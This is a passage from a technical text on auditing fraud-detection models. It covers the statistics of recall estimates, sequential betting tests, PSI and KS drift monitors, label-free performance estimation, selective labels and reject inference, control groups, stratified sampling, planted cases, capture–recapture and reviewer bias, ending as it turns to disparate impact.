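Even a fully labelled cohort gives only an estimate of recall. With 1,000 known frauds and a recall of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. A fall to 70% is therefore about eight standard errors and almost certainly real. For a single type of fraud with 50 cases, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the same fall is under two standard errors and could easily be chance. These figures treat the 80% as exact. If it was estimated from one earlier month with the same number of frauds, the fall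 is only about five standard errors with 1,000 cases and just over one with 50.

Manipulators usually change one method at a time, so measuring each type separately is the most informative, but the results are also the noisiest because each type has fewer cases. Pooling four months of the smaller type gives 200 cases, which makes the fall about three and a half standard errors, but the auditor has to wait longer.

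Testing more often creates more false alarms. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of signalling a change when nothing has changed. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the auditor tests ten types of fraud every month, the chance over the year is more than 99%, again assuming the tests are independent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the planned tests, so each of the twelve uses a significance level of about 0.4%. The auditor must decide the number of tests in advance, and small changes become harder to detect. If the level is halved at each test instead, the number need not be fixed, but the twelfth test has a level of about 0.001%.

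### Tests that allow continual checking

Sequential tests limit the overall chance of a false alarm however often the auditor checks. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing is wrong. To test whether recall has fallen below 80%, an auditor could start with an imaginary wealth of 1. For each fraud in a mature cohort, she multiplies her wealth by 1.5 if the system missed it and by 0.875 if the system caught it. At 80% recall, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the bet is fair.

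Under a fair bet, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). She can therefore raise the alarm at a wealth of 20 and have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if she checks after every fraud for years. If recall has fallen to 70%, her wealth typically reaches 20 after about 106 frauds. The whole company has that many in about three days, while a fraud type with 50 cases a month takes about two months. The label delay adds to both times.

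Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply this idea to gaps between groups. The auditor takes one case from each group at a time and updates her wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁))

To compare false-positive rates, the auditor uses only honest cases and sets Y to 1 if the system flagged the case and 0 if not. Before seeing each pair, she uses the results so far to choose a stake λ between −½ and ½. If both groups have the same rate, the bet is fair. If the system flags 0.9% of honest payments from one group and 0.4% from the other, a stake of 0.4 on the first group typically raises her wealth to 20 after about 3,000 pairs. A real auditor would need more pairs because she has to learn a good stake as she goes.

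The test still works if the model or the population changes. If a gap opens after months of equal treatment and lasts, the test will eventually detect it, but it may miss a gap that soon closes. The auditor can choose to ignore gaps below a tolerance ε. The expected wait then depends on how far the gap exceeds ε, so a tolerance of half the true gap makes the wait roughly four times as long.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected repeated tests were occasionally faster, but only when their false-alarm rates were above 50%. Tests with a halving correction were usually slower than betting and sometimes exceeded their intended false-alarm rate when the data drifted.

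Label delay affects comparisons of recall between groups more than comparisons of false-positive rates. In the payments example, the 200 missed frauds are a tiny fraction of the 994,205 unflagged payments, so counting them as honest for a few months barely changes the false-positive rate. If reviewers judge flagged payments correctly and quickly, an auditor can track gaps in that rate almost at once. To measure gaps in recall, the auditor has to wait for the late labels, and if one group reports fraud more slowly than another, comparing the two groups' payments at the same age can create a false gap or hide a real one.

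## Estimating drift when no outcomes are available

Until labels arrive, an auditor has only each case's features and the model's score. Some methods use these to check whether the distribution of features, P(x), has changed. Others estimate recall or precision, but they rely on an assumption about how features relate to fraud, and manipulators try to change that relationship.

### The population stability index

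Banks rely most on the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides the scores, or the values of one feature, into bands and records the share of cases in each band during a reference period, usually the one in which the bank built the model. Later she records the shares again and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the expected share in band i, taken from the reference period, and aᵢ is the actual share now. The result is 0 if no share has changed, and it grows as the shares move apart.

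A PSI below 0.1 is customarily read as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) attribute this reading to Lewis in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. Many fraud teams use a single alarm level of 0.2. These levels are quite tolerant. Suppose each of ten score bands held 10% of cases in the reference period. If the riskiest band doubles to 20% and the other nine shrink equally, PSI is only 0.08.

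Nobody derived the levels from their rates of false alarms or missed changes, and Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that banks use them without reference to those rates. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) calls the levels arbitrary constants that lead banks to rebuild models too often with small samples and not often enough with large ones.

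When nothing has changed, PSI multiplied by the number of new cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bands. With ten equal bands and 100 new cases, chance alone pushes PSI above 0.1 about 35% of the time. With a million new cases and no real change, PSI stays below 0.00002 in 95% of months, so the usual alarm level is thousands of times higher than random variation requires. PSI also becomes infinite if a band has cases in one period but not the other.

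### Tests on features and scores

A significance test accounts for sample size. One such test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, compares two samples of a single feature or of the scores. For each value, it finds the share of cases at or below that value in each sample, then takes the largest gap between the two shares as its statistic. It reports a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. The test assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful when fraud arrives in bursts.

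With large samples, the KS test finds even trivial changes statistically significant. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, men make up 50% of 100,000 customers when a bank builds its model, and 50.5% of another 100,000 later. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability, although hardly any bank would rebuild a model over that change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a similar experience with deployed supply-chain models, where every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

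One compromise is to measure the largest relative change in any band's share of cases and compare it with a limit the bank chooses. The bank can set a stricter limit for models whose errors would cost it more. Very small bands can still trigger false alarms, because a few extra cases change their share a lot.

Testing one feature at a time can also miss changes in how features combine. For example, large payments and payments to new shops might each remain as common as before while large payments to new shops become more frequent. To detect such changes, researchers measure a distance between whole sets of cases. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed a faster way to do this at the card company American Express. They describe it as statistical process control, the approach behind factory control charts, but the algorithm is a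 paired t-test. It splits the training data, a reference window and the new window into batches. It then measures how far each training batch is from a reference batch and from a new batch, and tests whether the average difference between these distances is zero.

Tan and colleagues tested several distances on artificial, normally distributed data with 100 features, running 100 simulations for each setting. The table shows how often three of the methods missed a change, from the smallest change tested to the largest. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence both measure the distance between batches.

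| Change in the data | KS test on each feature | Batches, MMD | Batches, KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean rises by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations | 0% throughout | 96% to 1% | 94% to 91% |
| Every variance rises by 0.5% to 10% | 98% to 0% | 97% to 8% | 69% to 0% |
| Features become correlated, at 0.05 to 0.08 | 91% to 99% | 63% to 3% | 5% to 0% |

These methods raised false alarms in 3% to 6% of simulations where nothing had changed, close to the intended 5%. No method was best at everything. The KS tests caught every shift in the means but almost no change in the correlations, which the KL version nearly always caught. The KS tests also had more data, 87,900 cases per window compared with 10,000, because the experiment gave each method about the same amount of computation. In a later experiment with 5,000 cases per window, the KS tests missed 91% of the smallest shifts in the means.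 The study did not include real payment data, which are much less regular than these simulations.

### Estimates from the model's own confidence

If a model gives each case a probability of fraud, auditors can use those probabilities to estimate how often its decisions are right. If the system approves a payment with a fraud probability of 2%, that decision has a 98% chance of being right, provided the model is calibrated. Averaging these chances over all cases gives an estimate of accuracy. In *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) found that this simple average often beat more complex estimators on synthetic data, although the ranking depended heavily on the situation.

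Accuracy says little about rare fraud, so confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) estimates each kind of right and wrong decision separately. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which applies it to a classifier of objects in the sky, gives the formulas. If p is a case's calibrated probability of fraud and t is the threshold for flagging it, then

estimated frauds caught = sum of p over cases with p ≥ t

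estimated false alarms = sum of (1 − p) over cases with p ≥ t

estimated frauds missed = sum of p over cases with p < t

In the payments example, a calibrated model would give the 5,795 flagged payments an average fraud probability of 13.8% and the other 994,205 an average of 0.02%. Adding up the probabilities in each group gives 800 frauds caught and 200 missed, so CBPE gives the correct recall of 80% without any new labels. Prati and de Faria used the same idea when they counted each unlabelled payment as a fraction of a fraud.

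Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, works even if the model's confidence scores are not true probabilities. The auditor starts with labelled data on which the model is, say, 90% accurate, and finds the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. The share of new cases above that level is the estimated accuracy. The method assumes that the share of cases above that level keeps matching the share of correct ones. It also estimates only accuracy, which would fall only from 99.48% to 99.43% if the payments system missed another 500 frauds.

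These estimators are convenient for an outside auditor because they need only the final model's outputs, as Roschewitz (2023) notes in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*. But calibration has to hold for the new cases. A change in P(x) alone can disrupt it, since payments with the same score may carry different risks and their mix can change. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) developed a method for that situation in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*. Rare classes can also disrupt calibration, and *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports better estimates from calibrating each class separately.

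A change in P(y|x) is harder to deal with, because the probabilities still describe earlier fraud and nothing in the new scores shows that they are out of date. According to Solozobov, CBPE usually overestimates performance in this situation.

### Correcting for a change in the amount of fraud

Lipton and colleagues proposed a different assumption in 2018, known as label shift: P(y) changes, but P(x|y), the look of fraudulent and of honest payments, does not. The system's recall and false-positive rate then stay at the values in its last confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong decisions on labelled data, and the share of payments it flags depends only on the base rate:

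flagged share = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

If fraud in the payments example halves to 500 cases, the system flags about 5,398 payments, or 0.53975%. The formula gives (0.0053975 − 0.005) ÷ (0.8 − 0.005) = 0.0005, or 500 frauds per million, which is correct. With more than two classes, the auditor solves similar equations together by inverting the confusion matrix. The organisation can use the new base rate to recalibrate its scores or reweight its training data.

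When fraud is rare, a small rise in the false-positive rate can distort the estimate, because false alarms make up most of the flags. If December shopping raises the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7%, the system flags 7,793 payments and the formula gives 3,513 frauds instead of 1,000. Fraudsters who disguise their payments break the assumption more directly, because they deliberately change what fraudulent payments look like.

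### What labels alone can reveal

Without labels, an auditor can detect only changes in P(x). *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* argues that any monitoring statistic that uses no labels is a function of the features, since the model computes its scores from them too. If P(x) stays the same, the distribution of that statistic also stays the same, whatever happens to P(y|x). An alarm that goes off by chance in 5% of ordinary months will therefore still go off in 5% of months after P(y|x) changes, if P(x) does not. Neither more unlabeled data nor a better statistic can raise that rate. CBPE and the label-shift correction can estimate performance only because they assume that part of the relationship between features and fraud has stayed the same.

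In practice P(x) seldom stays exactly the same, but rare fraud can leave it almost unchanged. Suppose that the people behind 500 of the 800 frauds the payment company used to catch learn to make their payments score as normal. Recall falls from 80% to 30%. The number of flags falls from 5,795 to 5,295, so the flagged share goes from 0.5795% to 0.5295%, and

PSI = (0.005295 − 0.005795) × ln(0.005295 ÷ 0.005795) + (0.994705 − 0.994205) × ln(0.994705 ÷ 0.994205)

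which is about 0.00005, roughly two thousand times below the lowest alarm level. This index could hardly have raised an alarm in any case. If the system flagged a single payment all month, PSI would still be only 0.05. For it to reach 0.1, the flagged share would have to rise almost ninefold, to about 5.1%.

The two methods that estimate performance do not reveal the problem either. For simplicity, the CBPE column below is calculated as if all flagged payments used to share one score and all unflagged payments another.

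| | True value | CBPE | Label-shift correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds in the month | 1,000 | 931 | 371 |
| Recall | 30% | 79% | 80% (assumed) |
| Precision | 5.7% | 13.8% | 5.6% |

CBPE treats the disguised payments as almost certainly honest. Even if the 500 frauds had previously scored close to 100%, its estimate of recall would be about 60%, twice the true figure. The label-shift correction gets precision nearly right because the false-positive rate has stayed the same, but it attributes the drop in flags to a 63% fall in fraud. A manager who saw that figure might reasonably employ fewer analysts.

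A simple count of flags does better than PSI here. The drop of 500 flags is more than six standard errors if payments are independent, and at 8.6% it would exceed a limit of, say, 5%. But the count would fall just as much if the false-positive rate fell from 0.5% to 0.45%, or if 625 of the 1,000 frauds stopped. Changes in honest customers' habits could easily cause a change of that size, or hide the drop by triggering 500 more false alarms. Only labels for the unflagged payments, for example from a random sample, can show which of these happened.

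Some researchers look for indirect signs of a change in P(y|x). One approach is to track how many cases fall near the model's decision boundary, as in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017). Another is to compare two different models and treat growing disagreement as a warning. Both can work if the new fraud looks unusual to at least one model. But as Solozobov points out, manipulators can design their cases to avoid the boundary, and two models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

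### Experiments with label-free monitors

Solozobov tested a combination of monitors on 590,540 e-commerce transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The model was trained on the first 30 days, and the monitors compared the scores, the features and the model's uncertainty in five later windows with that first period. Solozobov added random noise to three features in one version of the data, added noise and changed some labels in a second, and changed only labels in a third. The combined monitoring score moved clearly in all five windows in the first two versions. In the third, it moved in none of them, although the model's F1 fell from 0.162 in the first window to 0.008 in the last.

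That result was certain in advance, because the monitors take no labels as input. The drop in F1 also poorly simulates the effect of fraudsters disguising their transactions. The experiment relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate until recorded fraud fell from 3.6% of transactions to 0.2%, and rarer fraud lowers precision by itself. The model was already weak in the reference period, with an F1 of only 0.133.

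In the first window, the noise set off a strong signal but did no measurable harm to performance (F1 was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that shifts in the data do not always affect performance. Solozobov counted a detection when the monitoring score differed from its value for the same window without noise, but a company monitoring live payments has no noise-free version of its data to compare against.

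*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, by the same author, applies similar monitors to 1.37 million loans made by the online lender Lending Club from 2008 to 2018, using a model trained on the 2008 loans and never updated. Even without added faults, the feature PSI was above 0.5 in every later year, and from 2012 all four monitors were in alarm every year. The alarms reflected real changes in lending, which grew from 4,716 loans in 2009 to 376,905 in 2015, but monitors already in alarm could not signal a new problem. In 2013, adding heavy noise to three features raised the feature PSI only from 1.89 to 1.94. Flipping the labels of up to 25% of loans again had no effect.

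Most lenders update their models more often than that, which would make the figures smaller. But an auditor who moves the reference period forward with each update may never detect a change that accumulates slowly.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a gradual change in P(y|x) that reduced a model's precision. The model used a survey about mental health in technology companies to predict whether people had sought treatment, not to detect fraud. They built a simulator from the survey and weakened the link between one answer, whether mental health interferes with work, and seeking treatment. Over 21 steps, the link lost up to half its strength while the distribution of the answers stayed the same. Precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

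KS tests on the model's three most important features never raised an alarm, nor did a test for unusual combinations of features. A third monitor, the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence across 22 features, raised an alarm in 14 of the 21 steps, including the third, when precision was still 0.777, but not at a later step when precision was 0.656. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alarms to sampling noise, which is likely when a monitor takes the largest of 22 values from only 500 cases. A check for a five-point drop in precision first raised an alarm at the seventh step when labels were instant, but raised none before the simulation ended when labels were a month late.

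Solozobov cites a 2024 benchmark in which Lukats and colleagues tested unsupervised drift detectors on real data streams, covering more than 2,700 experimental configurations. No detector was best across all types and speeds of drift, and detectors that used only features could not detect a change in P(y|x) unless P(x) changed with it.

### What the monitors are good for

Label-free monitors need few resources and can give a result within minutes. They are best at catching broken data. Suppose a software update stops recording the shop's terminal for some payments, and the share of payments missing that field rises from 1% to 21%. PSI, calculated on missing versus present values, is about 0.65, far above the usual alarm levels. The model may be scoring those payments badly, and it would be a mistake to wait months for chargebacks to confirm it.

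They also catch crude shifts, such as a rush of nearly identical orders from fraudsters who have found a gap. For lenders, du Pisanie and colleagues defend stability measures as an early sign that predictions may no longer match customers' behaviour. But someone has to investigate each alarm. In one of their examples, a new lender checks every potential customer's credit record for marketing purposes. The model then rates everyone as riskier because of the extra credit enquiry, although nobody's finances have changed.

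An auditor can make these monitors more sensitive by applying them to smaller groups of cases. If the 500 disguised frauds were all among 5,000 gift-card purchases, 600 of which the system used to flag, the group's flagged share would fall from 12% to 2% and its PSI would be 0.19, compared with 0.00005 for all payments. But the auditor has to choose the right group, and watching hundreds of groups brings back the problem of repeated false alarms.

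Monitoring the features as well as the scores also helps, because two changes in the features can cancel out in the score. When one monitor signals a change and another does not, Solozobov recommends getting labels quickly for a sample of recent decisions instead of assuming that either is right.

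## Creating ground truth through random checks and planted cases

The disguised payments in the earlier example stay hidden because nobody investigates payments that score as safe. The payments company Stripe warns shops that nobody learns which blocked payments were really fraudulent. To find out the truth about either group, an organisation has to create the labels itself.

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients they already suspect have the disease, their estimate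 of the first test's accuracy will be misleading.

Lakkaraju and colleagues get around the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants a lenient judge released, since the court knows how those cases turned out. A model then picks the riskiest of them for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare the failure-to-appear rates of the two released groups. This works only if the judges received similar cases. A fraud team could use the same method to compare lenient and strict analysts, but an automatic threshold applies equally to every payment, so it provides no lenient decisions to learn from.

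### Reject inference in credit scoring

Lenders have long seen repayments only from people they lent to, so their labels are selective. Reject inference means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest method counts all of them as defaulters. Other methods use a model trained on accepted borrowers to label the rejected applicants, or give extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them. In parcelling, the lender groups rejected applicants by score and assumes a default rate for each group, usually higher than the rate for accepted borrowers with the same scores.

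Many of these methods assume that labels are missing at random. If a = 1 when the lender accepts an applicant, the assumption is

P(a | x, y) = P(a | x)

Reweighting assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded features, those who would repay and those who would default are equally likely to get a loan. This assumption fails if staff override the score because of something they did not record. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers. Reweighting also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls this rarely reasonable, because people whom experts always reject never appear in the labelled data, which leaves no cases to reweight.

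Some analysts avoid the missing-at-random assumption with a shadow variable, a feature that predicts repayment but had no effect on the lender's decision. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined 9,780 loan applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000 of them. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, had used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable. That feature hardly affected acceptance, but it hardly predicted default either, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10. The data were therefore compatible with good risks having 1.6 times or 630,000 times the odds of acceptance that bad risks had. None of the bank's other 12 features was suitable, nor were any of the six that Bücker checked in 1.8 million applications to Lending Club. Bücker proves that a lender that predicts default as well as it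 can will use every feature that helps, which leaves none to serve as a shadow variable.

In an experiment, the online lender Monedo approved 1,967 loans in Spain at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66% of these went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had accepted in the usual way. When they evaluated a model on accepted loans only, its estimated AUC was typically off by 0.123. Adding the rejected applicants to the evaluation, with random labels drawn according to their old scores, reduced the error to 0.011. Because this correction relies on the old scores, it would not work against fraudsters who have learned to score well.

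Reject inference improved training less than it improved evaluation. Kozodoi and colleagues tried nine correction methods, and only four ranked above ignoring the rejected applicants. The best, their own, raised AUC from 0.798 to 0.817, while counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered it to 0.668. They could tell the good corrections from the harmful ones only because they had the randomly granted loans.

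Specialists still disagree about whether reject inference helps. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some attribute any benefit to chance, while others see moderate gains. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) found that approving just 2% to 5% of rejected applicants was enough to show how badly a lender's past decisions were distorting its data, at almost no cost. But accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to run the experiment.

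### Reviewing unflagged cases at random

The simplest way to find missed cases is to draw unflagged cases at random and investigate them as thoroughly as flagged ones. The draw does not depend on any idea of what fraud looks like, so it can turn up a tactic nobody has thought of. But it takes many reviews when fraud is rare. The payment company misses 200 frauds among 994,205 unflagged payments, or one in 4,971, so finding ten takes roughly 50,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is about 8,300 hours, or five analysts working for a year.

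Even ten frauds give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the number of missed frauds runs from about 96 to 368, which puts recall between 68% and 89%. An auditor could not tell whether recall was still 80% or had fallen to 70%.

A smaller sample can be falsely reassuring. If an auditor reviews 3,000 payments and finds no fraud, the 95% upper limit on the missed rate is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, the system would still miss around 1,000 frauds, and recall could be as low as 45%. In this example, the auditor would find no fraud 55% of the time.

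For card fraud, waiting for customers to complain is usually cheaper than reviewing random cases. Random reviews are more useful for money laundering or welfare fraud, where there may be no victim to complain. Britain's welfare department uses a control sample of claims for comparison. Random reviews are also much cheaper when wrongdoing is common. If 2% of unflagged cases were bad, 500 reviews would find about ten.

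### Letting some blocked cases through

An organisation can check whether its blocks are right by approving a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block, then waiting for complaints. Tax and colleagues call this a control group and say that many e-commerce companies use one. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how Stripe does it, using invented numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold, and the company lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the threshold, so recall is 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or about 89%.

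Suppose the company in the payments example automatically blocks everything it flags. If it let 5% through, it would approve about 290 payments a month, 40 of them fraudulent. The fraud would cost about £5,300 a month at £132 per payment, UK Finance's average for remote-purchase fraud, minus whatever the company earns on the 250 honest payments. The company could then estimate its precision with a standard error of about two percentage points.

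A control group can also prevent a wrong diagnosis. Manapat describes retraining a fraud model after a year with the same features and algorithm, and getting much worse results. The main cause was that the earlier model had blocked many of the frauds the new one needed to learn from, although it was tempting to blame fraudsters for adapting.

The random draw should apply to a whole card or account. If the system draws again for each payment, a fraudster who retries a blocked payment 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

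Regulations or product constraints often rule out control groups, according to *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022). Tocker, who worked at Meta, tested statistical substitutes. One matches each blocked payment to the ten unblocked payments with the closest predicted risk and uses their outcomes in place of its unknown one. On public card data, this method's estimate of the share of fraud among 100 high-scoring payments was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. But in simulations where the risk model had the wrong form, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time. Matching also needs unblocked payments that resemble the blocked ones, and a strict blocking threshold may leave none.

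### Weighting the sample towards doubtful scores

Uniform sampling spends most of its effort on cases that are hardly in doubt. An auditor can instead sample doubtful cases more heavily and correct for this with weights. If case i has a probability πᵢ of entering the sample, and yᵢ is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise, then

estimated number of frauds = sum of yᵢ ÷ πᵢ over the sampled cases

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each selected case by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a fraud that had a one-in-20 chance counts as 20 frauds, as in Manapat's example. The estimate is right on average if every case had some chance of selection and the organisation recorded that chance.

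In stratified sampling, the auditor divides cases into bands, usually by score, and draws a set number from each. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests this on a model that identifies paragraphs about wages. The spread of the recall estimate fell from 0.034 with random sampling to 0.014 with 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. An auditor can also start from the model's predictions for all cases and use the sample to correct them. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) found that, with stratified samples, this method performed about as well as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

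Suppose that 190 of the payment company's 200 missed frauds are among the 20,000 unflagged payments with the highest scores, and that an auditor can review 10,000 payments. The table compares three ways of dividing those reviews. Its last column adds the 500 disguised frauds from the earlier example.

| Reviews of doubtful and safe-looking payments | Standard error of the estimate of 200 missed frauds | Chance of finding no safe-looking fraud after the new tactic |
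|---|---|---|
| 201 and 9,799 (uniform sampling) | 140 | 0.6% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 50 | 7% |
| 9,500 and 500 | 140 | 77% |

The even split is as precise as about 73,000 uniform reviews. Shifting more reviews to doubtful payments loses the whole gain in precision, because each fraud found among safe-looking payments then carries a very large weight. The auditor is also likely to miss the new tactic. If the auditor finds no fraud in the 500 reviews of safe-looking payments, estimated recall will be about 61%, while true recall is 30%. If the auditor finds one fraud there, it counts as 1,949 and the estimate drops to 12%.

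Manapat similarly recommends letting through many blocked payments that score just above the threshold and almost none with the highest scores. That gets the most information for a given amount of fraud let through, but it reveals little about honest people wrongly given very high scores. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) considers the opposite weighting, which favours people with the lowest predicted chance of a good outcome, because the system is otherwise least likely to observe them. If a misjudged group of this kind makes up 1% of rejected applicants and the lender approves 1% of rejections at random, correcting the error could take far more than 100 rounds. An auditor looking for unfair treatment therefore needs some of the highest-scoring cases too, even though more of them will be bad.

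### Planted cases and red teams

Testers create cases they know to be bad, plant them in the live system, and count how many it flags. With 100 planted payments and a recall of 80%, the standard error of the recall estimate is four percentage points, slightly smaller than with 50,000 random reviews.

*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) uses planted ratings to test a detector of fake reviews. The experiment takes blocks of 30 real Amazon reviews and changes six randomly chosen lower ratings to five stars. It then compares the detector's evidence of manipulation in the altered and original blocks. The two versions are otherwise identical, so any difference in evidence comes from the planted ratings. A separate experiment changes three, six or nine ratings to test how the evidence varies with the strength of the attack.

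Planted cases measure recall only for the tactics that the testers thought of. Copies of last year's fraud will overstate the recall of a detector trained on it, but the test should include some because fraudsters occasionally retry old methods to see whether they work again. For newer methods, Tax and colleagues suggest using attack trees, a technique from computer security that maps the possible routes to a target.

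In a red-team exercise, the testers look for their own ways past the system and change their approach when it blocks them. They may find a gap that random reviews would take years to reveal. But their success rate is a poor guide to the system's recall, since real manipulators have different skills and methods. In either kind of test, the organisation should remove the fake cases from its records before retraining. It should also avoid telling analysts when a test is under way, since they might then be more careful than usual.

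### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. An auditor can use two detectors in the same way. If one finds n₁ confirmed frauds, the other finds n₂, and m are on both lists, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the payment company runs a second detector on the same payments. It finds 500 frauds, including 400 of the 800 that the main system caught. The estimated total is 800 × 500 ÷ 400 = 1,000, which gives the correct recall of 80%. The company only has to investigate the second detector's flags instead of 50,000 random payments.

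The formula assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to catch a fraud the first caught than one it missed. In practice, some frauds are easy for both to catch. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 frauds are easy and 400 are hard. The main system catches 95% of the easy ones and 57.5% of the hard ones, and the second detector catches 70% and 20%. They still find 800 and 500 frauds, but now 445 are on both lists, so the estimated total is only 899 and recall appears to be 89% instead of 80%. A new tactic that evades both detectors would not affect the estimated total unless it also changed what they catch. Two models trained on the same labels are especially likely to miss the same frauds, so the auditor should treat the total estimated from them as a minimum. A list from a different kind of source, such as tips from other banks, is more likely to be independent.

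### When reviewers are wrong

Most of these methods rely on reviewers to decide what a case really was. Tocker calls manual fraud labelling "extremely noisy", and Tax and colleagues note that investigators overlook fraud when it is well hidden or they lack resources. But in a random sample, false accusations can distort the results more than overlooked frauds. Suppose the reviewers of 50,000 random payments find all ten frauds but also label one honest payment in 1,000 as fraudulent. They will report about 60 frauds, so the auditor will estimate 1,200 missed frauds instead of 200, and a recall of 40% instead of 80%. Having a second reviewer check every reported fraud would take only about 60 more reviews.

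Reviewers may also defer to the score. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes over-relying on risk scores and looking for familiar fraud patterns as predictable human habits. If the payment company's reviewers wrongly confirmed 5% of the honest payments that the system flagged, confirmed frauds would rise from 800 to 1,050. Measured precision would be 18% instead of 14%, and the next model would learn from the wrong labels.

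Few studies have measured how often fraud analysts defer in this way. Tax and colleagues cite a study by Weerts and colleagues that found no strong evidence that explanations of a model's scores made investigators more accurate or efficient. Some other studies of explanations used untrained online workers, who may behave differently from professionals.

An organisation can measure how much reviewers defer to a detection system's score by hiding the score for a random half of flagged cases. If reviewers confirm 18% of cases when they see the score and 14% when they do not, the score is influencing them. Including some cases with known outcomes would show whether reviewers are more accurate with or without the score. Randomly chosen unflagged cases should go into the same queue, also without scores, because reviewers who know a case is part of a random check will expect it to be legitimate.

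### The ethics of deliberate risks and random checks

When an organisation lets a known risk through, someone else may be harmed. A card company can refund a defrauded customer, but a borrower who defaults on an experimental loan may be left with debts and a damaged credit record. At Monedo, about 1,300 of the 1,967 randomly approved loans went bad. The other 670 or so were repaid, some by people the lender would normally have turned away. No amount of information would justify letting some cases through, such as payments to a suspected terrorist group.

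The main objection to random investigations is that nearly everyone investigated is honest. A cardholder may never notice that an analyst looked at a payment, but a benefit claimant might have to hand over bank statements and worry about losing an income. But random selection gives everyone the same chance of being chosen, whereas a detection system may repeatedly flag the same kinds of people. The organisation can reduce the harm by checking records it already holds before contacting anyone, and by continuing to pay benefits during the check.

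Some safeguards leave gaps in the results. If a company never lets through payments above £500 that its system would block, the auditor cannot use the control group to check whether the system is right to block large payments, and reweighting the smaller ones will not help. The auditor should then report precision only for payments up to £500.

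## Measuring disparate impact across groups

A detection system has a disparate impact if it burdens one group more than another, even if its rules look neutral and nobody intended the difference. The burden is what follows a flag, such as a delayed payment, a refused application, an investigation or a closed account. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) studies bank account applications made with stolen or invented identities, where a false positive means the bank refuses an account to an honest person. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*, add that a wrongly declined card does more harm when the customer is buying essentials rather than luxuries.

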